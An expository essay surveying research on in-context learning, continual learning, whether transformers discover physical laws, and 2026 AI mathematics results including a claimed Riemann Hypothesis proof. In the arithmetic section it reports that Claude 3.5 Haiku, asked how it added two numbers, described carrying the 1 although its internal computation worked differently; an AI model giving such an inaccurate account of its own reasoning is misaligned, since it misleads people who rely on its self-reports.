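Suppose the prompt gives two examples, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and asks about 3. Multiplying the query 3 by the keys 1 and 2 gives scores of 3 and 6. Weighting the values 2 and 4 by these scores gives 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30. The layer multiplies this by 0.2, which is the step size of 0.4 divided by the number of examples, and predicts 6. One step of gradient descent on the same examples would move W from 0 to 2 and give the same answer, but the layer reaches it without changing any weights.

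Von Oswald and colleagues then checked whether ordinary training finds this solution. They trained attention layers on random problems, each with a new rule and ten examples whose inputs were ten numbers long. A single trained layer made almost the same predictions as one well-tuned gradient step, and after a simple rescaling its weights matched those the researchers had derived by hand. Networks with two and five layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps and matched an improved form of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step.

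Most of these networks lacked the exponential, and the match was less close in those that had it. When inputs and outputs arrived as separate tokens, as they would in ordinary text, two layers performed only one gradient step, because the first was used to pair each input with its output. The networks were also small and were trained only on regression.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tested a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights and found that in-context learning and gradient descent responded differently to the order of the examples and changed the model's output probabilities in different ways. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) points out that giving gradient descent the examples one after another easily reduces the difference over order. It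 also notes that a transformer could in theory train a smaller transformer inside its forward pass, but that nothing indicates real models do this.

A network can acquire a fairly general learning procedure if it needs one to do well in training. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, made new tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by mixing the pixels with a random matrix and shuffling the labels. A transformer read labelled images from one task and had to label the next image. When it trained on few tasks, it memorised them. With more tasks, it learned to recognise which training task it was seeing. A large enough network needed at least 8,192 training tasks before it could improve on unseen tasks as it read more examples.

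After 99 examples, this transformer correctly labelled 62% of clothing pictures, although it had trained only on digits. A network updated by gradient descent after each of 99 examples got 51%. On small colour photographs, the transformer got 19% and the other network got 15%, where guessing gets 10%. So fixed weights can hold a learning procedure that works on new material, and for short runs it can beat a hand-written one such as gradient descent. Kirsch and colleagues also found that such learners are limited more by how much memory they can use for the next prediction than by how many weights they have.

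### An imitator that has to keep learning

Byrnes accepts that in-context learning can reproduce a few steps of real weight updates. In March 2026 he argued that it can't go much further, and that a model cannot learn by imitation how to keep learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Byrnes sets a demanding standard, which remembering a customer's preferences doesn't meet. His examples are AlphaZero, which got better over a huge number of games against itself, and a person who spends 20 years becoming an expert. In both cases, each new skill builds on earlier ones, and the learner discovers things that nobody has demonstrated.

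His first thought experiment concerns a deep Q-network, a program that DeepMind built in 2013 to play Atari games. The network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each move it shifts the estimate toward

r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward it just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less. The weights change each time, and over a million or more updates the program goes from random moves to skilled play.

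Suppose we train a transformer to predict every move the Q-network makes as it learns the game Breakout from the beginning. We then freeze the transformer and let it play by choosing the moves it predicts. Byrnes expects it to imitate the play in its training data passably well. But if the Q-network would have kept improving over another 10 million moves, he doubts that the frozen transformer would also improve and find strategies that were not in that data.

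Solomonoff induction would pass this test, because the Q-network with its update rule is one of the programs it considers. Training a transformer can only select from the computations that a forward pass with fixed weights can perform. To pass, the model would have to use its temporary activations to reproduce the effect of millions of weight updates in another network. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run it.

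Byrnes's argument is about what is practical, and he offers no proof. One commenter on his post imagined a recurrent network that carries forward a summary of up to a billion numbers, which in principle could store another learner's weights and update them at each step. Byrnes agreed that such a network could exist but thought training would never find it and it would run many orders of magnitude too slowly. Another commenter trained an LSTM to imitate a simple strategy for choosing between slot machines over 50 rounds, and reported that it continued to learn correctly up to round 100. This is real extrapolation, but the strategy needs little more than a running count and average for each machine.

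Research on algorithm distillation seems to contradict Byrnes more directly. In 2022 Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind trained a transformer on the complete learning histories of reinforcement learners, and reported that it then improved at new tasks with its weights fixed. Byrnes calls the result misleading because the new tasks were so similar to the old ones that the transformer could have learned good strategies for that type of task instead of learning how to learn.

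A commenter answered with a later paper in which Kirsch and others disguised one learner's history in many random ways and tested the imitator on quite different control problems. Byrnes and the commenter argued about a graph in which the imitator scored far above its teacher. Byrnes suspected that the graph covered only the beginning of the teacher's training and that the imitator had also trained on the teacher's later, better attempts. The commenter conceded the point but still thought, less confidently, that the results on other control problems might hold up.

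Byrnes proposed a cleaner test in which the training data ends well before the teacher reaches its best play, to see whether the imitator surpasses everything it has seen. He had found no paper reporting such a result. The experiment with digits and clothing avoids his objection, since that network learned from correct labels and had no teacher to copy. But it covers only 99 examples, far short of a million updates.

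### A model without linear algebra

Byrnes's other thought experiment is closer to the work people want AI to do. It concerns linear algebra, the study of matrices, which are grids of numbers that transform lists of numbers. Linear algebra underlies much of physics, statistics and computing. Byrnes imagines training a language model on text with linear algebra and everything that depends on it removed, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in the model's prompt. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail to answer hard questions that go beyond the books, and could not develop the subject further.

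Byrnes's reason is that the concepts depend on one another. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the pair (1, 1) into (3, 3), because 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 and 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. The result points in the same direction and is three times as long, so (1, 1) is called an eigenvector of the matrix. To follow this, a reader has to know how to multiply a matrix by a pair of numbers, and the next chapter will use eigenvectors to define something else. Byrnes says that to someone who knows none of the subject, most sentences in the textbook are "gobbledygook" that connects one meaningless term to another.

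A student would get through it in weeks or months, because her brain changes as she reads, and a sentence that made no sense in the first week is clear by the fifth. Byrnes adds that if she could send her notes back in time, they would not help her earlier self much. A textbook is already more or less a set of notes from someone who understands the subject, and owning one doesn't give a person that understanding.

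Nobody had run this experiment when Byrnes wrote, and models trained only on old text are the nearest substitute. The experiment would be hard to run well because filtering out everything that depends on linear algebra would also remove a lot of other science, so the model might fail because it was worse at mathematics. A fair version would compare two copies of the same model, one that reads the textbooks in its prompt and one that trains on them. If only the second copy could do the problems, the result would strongly support Byrnes. If both failed, it would suggest that the model was too small or had too little data.

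In the meantime he cites indirect evidence. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, which makes sense if models can use concepts from training much better than concepts from a prompt. Some people doing very original work report that models drift back to familiar ideas. Models also do worse in large private codebases with conventions that appear nowhere on the internet. These observations fit his view but have other explanations. For example, a model could fail in such a codebase because its harness gave it the wrong files.

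### Layers, and what writing adds

The main technical support for Byrnes's prediction is a version of his 2020 point that the number of layers limits a transformer's serial depth, meaning how many steps it can perform in sequence. If understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, the steps need successive layers. A longer prompt gives every layer more material to work on in parallel but adds no layers.

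If the numbers inside the network have limited precision, one forward pass can solve only problems in a complexity class called TC0. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. Each gate switches on if enough of its inputs are on. TC0 includes adding two very long numbers, but probably not tracking the order of five cups through an unlimited series of swaps, though nobody has proved this.

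But a fixed number of layers can handle long sequences of swaps. A network could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps would take about ten rounds, and GPT-3 has 96 layers. TC0 describes behaviour as inputs grow without limit, so membership in TC0 does not determine whether a particular model can understand a particular textbook.

Learning is harder to shorten in this way because each update to a neural network depends on the errors that remain after the previous one, and there is no known general method for compressing a million updates into 20 rounds. One commenter concluded that a forward pass through D layers can perform at most about D steps of gradient descent, however long the prompt is. This agrees with von Oswald's experiments, where each extra layer added roughly one more step.

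With the cups, a model can get around the limit by writing down their order after each swap. Byrnes grants that a model could in principle emulate any computer by writing out its reasoning, but he doubts that it could come to understand linear algebra this way.

Another commenter disagreed, arguing that the cache of keys and values, which a transformer keeps for every token at every layer, can do the same job as updated weights. If a model works out what a matrix is and writes a clear explanation, the cache for the explanation's final full stop can hold a rich representation of the new concept once the early layers have processed the text. Later passes can then use that concept from an early layer and build the next one on it. Reinforcement learning could reward models for writing explanations that they themselves can easily use.

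Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain explanations, and that the model's notes only add more text of the same kind. On each pass, the model looks at the whole collection "with fresh eyes" and has the same number of layers to make sense of it. He doubts that any text could explain eigenvectors within one pass to a model that had never seen the subject.

"Fresh eyes" is a slight exaggeration, because the cache keeps results from every layer. But the lower layers can't use the upper layers' results, so a chain of ideas has to fit within the layers unless writing shortens it. Writing does shorten it in the cup example, because a note that the order is now 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 is as easy to read after a thousand swaps as after one.

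The answer is less clear for linear algebra. A note might describe an eigenvector as an arrow that the matrix stretches without turning, which takes only everyday ideas to understand. That would be enough for some questions, but proving new theorems takes a large stock of such facts and a sense of which ones matter. Byrnes and the commenter disagree about how much of a new subject a model can put into notes that it can read easily using concepts it already has, and neither has measured this. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at it, but added that automating AI research may not require it, because that work can draw on concepts from statistics and computing that models already have.

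Letting the first layer read the previous token's final layer directly might remove some of the difficulty, because the model would no longer have to pass on complicated results one written token at a time. In the comments, a sceptic's likely reply was that the first layer's weights would still contain no knowledge of matrices. An optimist could answer that the weights would only need to contain a learning rule, while the activations would hold the subject matter. Kirsch's image learner works this way on a small scale.

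### Changing the weights

The obvious alternative is to keep training the model while people use it. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. Training on new material changes weights that old skills depend on, so the old skills get worse. Researchers first saw this in small networks more than 35 years ago, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing old data with the new, but this is slow and expensive.

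Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes fewer computing resources because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small correction. A matrix W becomes W + BA, where B has few columns and A has few rows. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With eight columns in B and eight rows in A, the two together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Keeping the original weights protects what the model learned earlier, but a correction this small can hold only a limited amount of new information.

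Making even a small correction usually takes many training steps. Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI published in February 2026, trains a second network to produce the correction immediately from a document, so information can move from a prompt into weights without a training run. However, the second network has to estimate what training would have produced, and its estimate has to fit into the small correction. A commenter suggested to Byrnes that much larger corrections might hold whole new fields of knowledge. Byrnes did not think the existing method qualified as real continual learning.

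Google researchers have tried building the updates into the architecture. Their Titans design, from December 2024, includes a memory network that changes its weights as it reads, with larger changes when the input is more surprising. *Nested Learning*, from 2025, extends this to a model called Hope, in which some blocks update often and others slowly, so that the slower blocks can take in new information without losing what they hold. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes an experiment in which the researchers modified a Llama model with 8 billion weights in this way and had it learn to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with very little written material. With ordinary in-context learning, adding Kalamang badly damaged the model's performance on Manchu. With three levels of memory, it kept nearly all of its ability in Manchu.

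This is better evidence of accumulation than a long prompt can give, but learning a new language is an easier test than learning linear algebra, because most Kalamang words refer to things the model already has words for. Ordinary attention still beats Hope at finding and copying details from a prompt. The largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion weights, so nobody knows how the design behaves at the size of a leading system. Serving users would also cost more if each user's copy changed separately, because companies now save money by sharing one set of weights among thousands of users.

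Ali Behrouz, the nested learning paper's lead author, said he doubted the method was enough to solve continual learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that the method was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less." He also pointed out that people still prepare the data in advance. A humanlike learner would have to collect its own data from new experience and work out what problem it was trying to solve.

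In July 2026, researchers compared several kinds of method under one protocol. They turned existing benchmarks into sequences in which new subjects arrived and old facts went out of date. Methods that rewrite the prompt adapted quickly to each stage but did worse on later ones. Distillation, in which a model trains on outputs from a better-informed model or from a copy of itself, accumulated knowledge steadily but was poor at replacing facts that had changed. Compressing the context saved computation but didn't make the model much better at learning new tasks. Online reinforcement learning, which updates the weights from rewards during the work, handled changed facts best but did worse when the rewards were noisy.

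The researchers concluded that continual learning is not a single capability and that different kinds of change need different kinds of update. This is mildly discouraging for anyone hoping for one simple algorithm, but it may only show that nobody has found a method that handles every kind of change. Brains seem to manage with a few cooperating systems. In one common account, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the cortex absorbs them slowly. The benchmarks also tested existing subjects, so a method could do well on all of them and still be unable to develop a new subject.

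### A missing idea or ordinary engineering

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in June 2025 that the lack of continual learning was a "huge huge problem" and that he did not expect a solution within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that some evidence suggested the problem was easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Amodei and Douglas may know of unpublished results, but their company also benefits if people believe them.

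Amodei has suggested that longer prompts might help a lot. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online essay, describes how this could work without a breakthrough. After each task, the model writes short notes that stay in its prompt and saves longer documentation in files. Suppose the prompt holds a million tokens and a task needs half of them. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes for each, the other half fills up in 50 days. The essay predicts that by then a newer model will be able to compress the notes and continue. Developers could train models to write better notes by scoring how well a fresh copy performs with them and penalizing length.

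For much office work this may be enough. But the essay distinguishes having the right information from becoming more intelligent, and in its view intelligence will improve only when the developer trains the next model. Byrnes makes nearly the same distinction, between information and knowledge. The disagreement is mainly over how much valuable work requires more than information. The essay's scheme could keep a model useful in a company for years. Byrnes considers a data centre sealed for a century. He thinks a population of human-level minds inside it would have founded new sciences, and that language models relying on their prompts would not.

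Each new generation of models trains on more recent text, some of it about the successes and failures of earlier models, so new information does eventually get into the weights. One commenter argued that a series of models is therefore already a continual learner. But the series learns only every few months, and people choose the data, fix the faults and decide what counts as an improvement. Byrnes predicts that without outside help, a group of language models could not invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights. A commenter countered with a recent system that made mathematical progress by training on computer-checked proofs. Byrnes replied that people did mathematics for centuries without proof-checking software.

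Transformer and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* both report that, at the start of 2026, no frontier model in public use updated its weights from its users' conversations. The memory features in ChatGPT and Claude store notes and put them back into the prompt. Douglas's prediction has until the end of the year to come true. If it comes true through a short loop that gathers experience and runs gradient descent on it, the existing algorithm will have needed only a small addition. Byrnes's narrower claim would still hold in that case, because the continual learning would come from the loop and not from anything the model had learned by imitation.

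## Planetary orbits and new mathematics: whether models find rules and ideas they were not given

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions without knowing why they moved that way. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also covers tides and cannonballs. A model trained only to predict could learn only the shapes of orbits, as Kepler did, or also the law that explains them, as Newton did. Researchers have tested this by training transformers solely on orbits.

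### Accurate predictions, wrong forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They wrote each system as a sequence of 1,000 positions, recorded either a week or six months apart. They cut each axis into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token, so predicting the next position became the same kind of task as predicting the next word. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion of these tokens.

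In systems outside its training data, the model's average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

To find out what the model had learned, Vafa and colleagues looked at how it learned something else. The way it generalised from a few examples would reveal its inductive bias. In Newton's account, everything that happens next depends on the state: the masses of the bodies and their relative positions and velocities. The researchers made 100 small datasets in which the right answer was always a simple function of the state. They fine-tuned (briefly trained further) a separate copy of the model on each dataset and compared the copies' answers for pairs of new inputs:

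I(x_i, x_j) = −E_D[ (m_D(x_i) − m_D(x_j))² ]

Here m_D is the copy fine-tuned on dataset D, and E_D is the average over the datasets. If the model relies on the state, every copy should give nearly the same answer to two inputs with nearly the same state, and the value of I should be close to zero. The model often gave different answers for very similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

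They then tested the force itself, F = G m₁m₂/r². They fine-tuned the model on forces from thousands of systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. This method searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of the predictions gave five different formulas, and none was Newton's. For comparison, they gave the true state to a simple learner that looks up the two most similar known cases. The same search recovered the correct law from this learner's predictions all five times.

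This result is less exotic than the strange formulas make it look. One of them is cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). If m₁ is the planet's mass in units of the sun's mass, it is never above 0.001 in these data, and the formula is constant to within a few parts in a million. The search had probably found nothing to fit in that sample, rather than a rival law of gravity. The simple learner also had an advantage, because a small planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so nobody could work it out from the positions. But Vafa and colleagues also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where this problem does not arise, and the search again returned a wrong formula.

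The researchers found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. Models trained on lists of moves almost always chose a legal next move. When fine-tuned to output the whole board, they often produced boards with some squares wrong but the right set of legal moves, so they had kept mainly the information about the board that they needed to predict moves. That information still helped with some new tasks. A transformer trained on moves correctly identified which colour had more pieces 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without that training.

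The researchers also tested three leading language models of 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt gave 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without mentioning that these numbers were forces. The models had to predict the remaining forces and mostly did badly, although Newton's law of gravitation must appear in their training text many thousands of times. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have appeared since.

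### Whether the physics was missing or hidden

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame part of the failure on the tokens. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are neighbours in space, but their embeddings start as unrelated random numbers, so the model has to learn from scratch which positions are close together. They found that the original model's embeddings formed only a rough map of space, in which a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, the model can't calculate the distances it needs to work out the force.

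They trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves and added random noise to the inputs so that the models learned to recover from their own small errors. They then used linear probes, which estimate a known quantity as a weighted sum of the numbers inside a network. When a model was given 100 earlier positions, the probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it was given only the last two positions, the probes recovered the force better (0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

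Over a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives

next ≈ 2 × current − previous − GM (current / r³) Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the last adds the star's pull. A model given only two positions has to calculate the pull, while one given 100 can continue the curve.

This is good evidence that a transformer can learn to represent force, but weaker evidence that a transformer can discover force on its own. Liu and colleagues limited the model to two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two. Models that saw more positions predicted better, so selecting for lower loss would have favored them over the Newtonian model. A scientist in a new field doesn't know in advance which information to ignore, and a general learning algorithm would have to find that out for itself.

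In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object to the test itself because they think the fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment using a linear probe and left the trained weights unchanged. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for the same kind of probe applied to the raw positions and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned model. All the stars in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, and the network's encoding of speed and distance got worse during fine-tuning.

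The original model therefore contained something close to the force, although the probe's error still averaged about 25%. But a probe can find information that a network never uses. Vafa and colleagues had already made this point, which is why they tested how the model learns. Fine-tuning is also a normal way to teach a model a new task. If a little narrow data erases what the model knew about motion, the learning method has a weakness as well as the test, one that resembles catastrophic forgetting.

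Giving the model some physics helps. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to predict a planet's positions and also to estimate its angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. The forecasts improved even though the model didn't use the estimate to make them. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a model that received no physical labels and predicts its own internal summary of what comes next. The frequencies inside it varied with the size of the orbit to the power −1.4991, very close to the −1.5 in Kepler's third law. But that law was already known, and the researchers knew to look for this relationship.

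### A rule for a clock and heuristics for sums

Gradient descent does sometimes find an exact rule. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 = 37. The model trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and at first it memorised those and failed on the rest. After thousands of passes through the same data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose quickly to almost 100%.

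The network had learned to turn numbers into angles. On this clock, 100 is 100/113 of a turn and 50 is 50/113. Together they make one full turn and another 37/113. The network combined the angles with standard identities from trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and did this at several frequencies at once, which made the right answer stand out. Nobody had told it about angles, and the training data contained none. In a small way, it had formed a concept that it wasn't given. The researchers had also applied a steady pressure toward small weights, which eventually removed the memorised answers. But the clock has only 113 numbers, so the experiment can't show whether the network would have extended its rule to larger ones.

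Large language models seem to add differently. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 3 and several other models and found many separate neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range or with a certain remainder after division, and make the matching answers more likely. They found neither a lookup table nor a carrying procedure. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates that the total is near 92, another computes the last digit, 5, from 6 and 9, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described carrying the 1 instead.

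This method can give exact answers, because a rough estimate and a correct last digit are enough to identify a single number. For example, only one number from 88 to 97 ends in 5. But the estimate has to be accurate to within about five however long the numbers are, and for a 20-digit sum that is nearly as hard as the original problem. A method like this would explain why GPT-3's accuracy fell so quickly on longer numbers.

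Both networks are transformers trained by gradient descent. The small one went over a single task thousands of times, while addition is a tiny part of what a language model learns to predict. The heuristics inside a language model therefore show that gradient descent often finds something that works on most of the text, not that it cannot find rules.

### Right on every input

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, argue that working on most inputs is the wrong goal. They work at Google DeepMind, and their subject is deductive reasoning, where one wrong step can ruin a conclusion. Ordinary training tries to minimise the average error over the inputs a model is likely to meet:

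L(θ) = E_x[ error of θ on x ]

Exact learning, which the computer scientist Dana Angluin introduced in the 1980s, tries to minimise the worst error on any input:

L*(θ) = max_x [ error of θ on x ]

In one of their examples, the task is to say whether the first of two m-digit binary numbers is at least as large as the second. A program that checks whether the first is *strictly* larger is wrong only when the numbers are equal, which happens in one random pair out of 2^m. With 20 digits, it is right 99.9999% of the time. György and colleagues prove that with fewer than 2^(m−1) random examples, any learner has at least a one in four chance of failing to identify one of these two rules. This threshold is about 500,000 examples for 20-digit numbers and 560 trillion for 50-digit numbers.

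A plain feedforward network has no reason to favour the right rule over the wrong one. If you swap the two numbers and also swap "yes" and "no", the rule "at least as large" turns into "strictly larger", and the network has no built-in preference between the two numbers or between the two answers. The researchers say a similar result holds for transformers.

The proof is convincing, but it applies to any algorithm that learns only from random labeled examples, including the brain's and any simple one that someone might discover. A teacher could make the rule clear by showing a single pair of equal numbers or by stating the rule, so György and colleagues recommend better teaching. When they trained a small transformer to write out each deduction in logic puzzles, it got 100% on new puzzles like those in training and 99.9% on puzzles generated differently, which they still count as a failure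 to learn exactly.

People fail by that standard too. Someone who makes a mistake in one long sum out of a thousand still understands addition, and gets reliable answers by checking the work. The best reply to György and colleagues is that a fallible learner with a good way of checking itself can be a general intelligence. In formal mathematics, a program can reject every invalid proof, so a model's mistakes waste time but don't produce false theorems. György and colleagues answer that something still has to translate the problem into formal language, and they cite a 2025 system that did this correctly for 76% of familiar problems and 46% of unfamiliar ones.

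Since the 1990s, Gary Marcus has made the related argument that people use variables, as in "whatever x is, return x", and that a network without them can't reliably apply what it has learned to new combinations. In one demonstration, he trained a network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. A person given 1111 after those examples will usually copy it, but the network returned 1110, because the last digit had always been 0 in training. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni similarly found in 2018 that networks that had learned "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" could almost never carry out "jump twice".

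Lake and Baroni also published the strongest reply, in 2023. They trained a standard transformer on a long series of small invented languages. The meanings of the words kept changing, so memorising them did not help, but learning to combine them did. Given a new set of words, people followed the instructions correctly about 80% of the time, and the network did about as well and made similar mistakes. Since the architecture was standard, the improvement came from the choice of training tasks. But the network still failed when an instruction needed a longer output than any in training. Lake and Baroni had also designed the tasks to reward the skill they wanted, much as developers do when building exercises for reinforcement learning.

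### Models that stop before the discovery

A more ambitious test, similar to Byrnes's thought experiment about linear algebra, is to train a model only on text from before a scientific discovery and see whether it can make the discovery. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has suggested a cutoff of 1911 to test whether a model could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

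Researchers at the University of Zurich and their collaborators have built models of roughly this kind. Their Ranke-4B family, announced in late 2025, has four billion weights and includes versions with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. They intended the models mainly for studying how people of the time wrote and thought. Nobody seems to have published a case of such a model rediscovering a major theory from after its cutoff.

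A failure would be hard to interpret. The Zurich models trained on about 80 billion tokens, which is under 1% of what Llama 3 used. By the rule of 20 tokens per weight, that is enough text for about four billion weights, a small model by current standards. An earlier cutoff would leave less text, enough only for an even smaller model.

A success could also be misleading, because modern introductions and wrongly dated scans can leak later knowledge into old text. The person writing the prompts also knows the answer, and asking the right question can be a large part of a discovery. By 1911 Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and mathematicians had developed the geometry he would need. Getting from there to general relativity would be extraordinary, but the model would have started with many of the concepts.

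### Problem sets and batches of proofs in 2026

Today's models can be tested in a different way, on problems that are still open. The 2026 results are remarkable, but how much they show about discovery depends on who checked them and what was already known.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that Epoch AI collected from mathematicians. A program compares each answer with the one supplied by the problem's author. The best model solved about 5% of the problems in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. It then solved the last problem that no model had yet solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The corrections fixed errors in 42% of the problems across all of FrontierMath. Tier 4 measures the ability to solve very hard problems, but it cannot show that a model has discovered something new, because the problems' authors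 already had the answers.

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems that an online database listed as unsolved. Early in 2026, Tony Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported running a system based on the company's Gemini model on 700 of them. Human experts checked the promising answers. The system resolved 13 problems, but eight of these already had solutions in the literature that the database had missed. The other five solutions appeared to be new. Some further answers were correct for the problem as written but missed what Erdős had evidently meant. Using a fixed list allows failures to be counted too, and the five new solutions amount to less than 1% of the 700 problems. The researchers suspected that many of the solved problems had stayed open because few people had looked at them.

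In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians will need a long time to read the manuscripts and decide which ones matter. Readers also can't work out the model's success rate unless OpenAI publishes the failed attempts.

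The month before, OpenAI had claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* says the solution is for a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars and used 10,000 AI agents. Many people find the result credible, but it has no formal recognition yet. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, said OpenAI had used the same approach that he and Levent Alpöge had been pursuing with AI tools. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Outsiders can't tell from the proof where its main idea came from.

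### The Riemann Hypothesis

The most important claim came on 20 November 2026, when Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from the negative even integers, are complex numbers with real part 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers.

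Alpöge posted a four-page note and a proof in Lean. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement at the top of a file, but people still have to check that the statement is the right one, as Hindustan Times points out. This is the translation problem that György and colleagues raised.

International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main mathematics library, certified both the statement and the proof on 21 November after a one-day check. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the library's version of the hypothesis, and separate programs then checked the proof. The joint statement certified the classical hypothesis but not the much broader Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which Alpöge says his method also proves.

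The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided by early December whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. These requirements are partly about whether mathematicians understand the proof, which is about 17 million lines long. Reading it at one line a second for 40 hours a week would take more than two years.

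Alpöge's note partly explains who contributed what. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting that resembles the whole numbers. His method depends on a technique from calculus that doesn't work for the whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and says it "far outpaced" him near the end. He also says that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his description of them might make no sense.

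The proof was not an obvious extension of earlier work. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic said in August it didn't expect the methods Claude was then using to lead to a proof. Mathematicians had also failed to find one in more than 160 years.

James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medallist, was "super excited" about the solution but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, and said that nobody fully understands it yet. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that Steven Strogatz of Cornell said the work reached the pinnacle of mathematical research and credited Alpöge with guiding Claude. Brian Conrad, who supervised a rival claimant's doctorate, criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof he did not fully understand.

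That rival, Alessandro Masullo, released an incomplete proof on the same day, after nearly 12 years of work without AI. Conrad considers it credible. If Masullo completes it, mathematicians can compare it with Claude's proof of the same theorem and see whether Claude's contains ideas that a person would not have used, or lacks ideas that a person needed.

### Old concepts or new ones

None of these mathematicians claims that Claude invented a new branch of mathematics. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile came closest to addressing this when he said that a correct and *understood* proof would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics that are so far only partly connected. He called it "something like a Rosetta Stone", according to International Business Times. But such a dictionary is useful only if people or other models can apply it to new problems.

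A good definition shortens many arguments, which suggests a way to look for new concepts. Since the proof is in Lean, researchers can list every definition that isn't already in the library, measure how much longer the proof becomes without each one, and see which ones later proofs use. The 17 million lines might contain a few powerful new ideas that nobody has extracted yet, or they might be an enormous calculation with familiar ideas, as one would expect from what Achille and Soatto call a savant.

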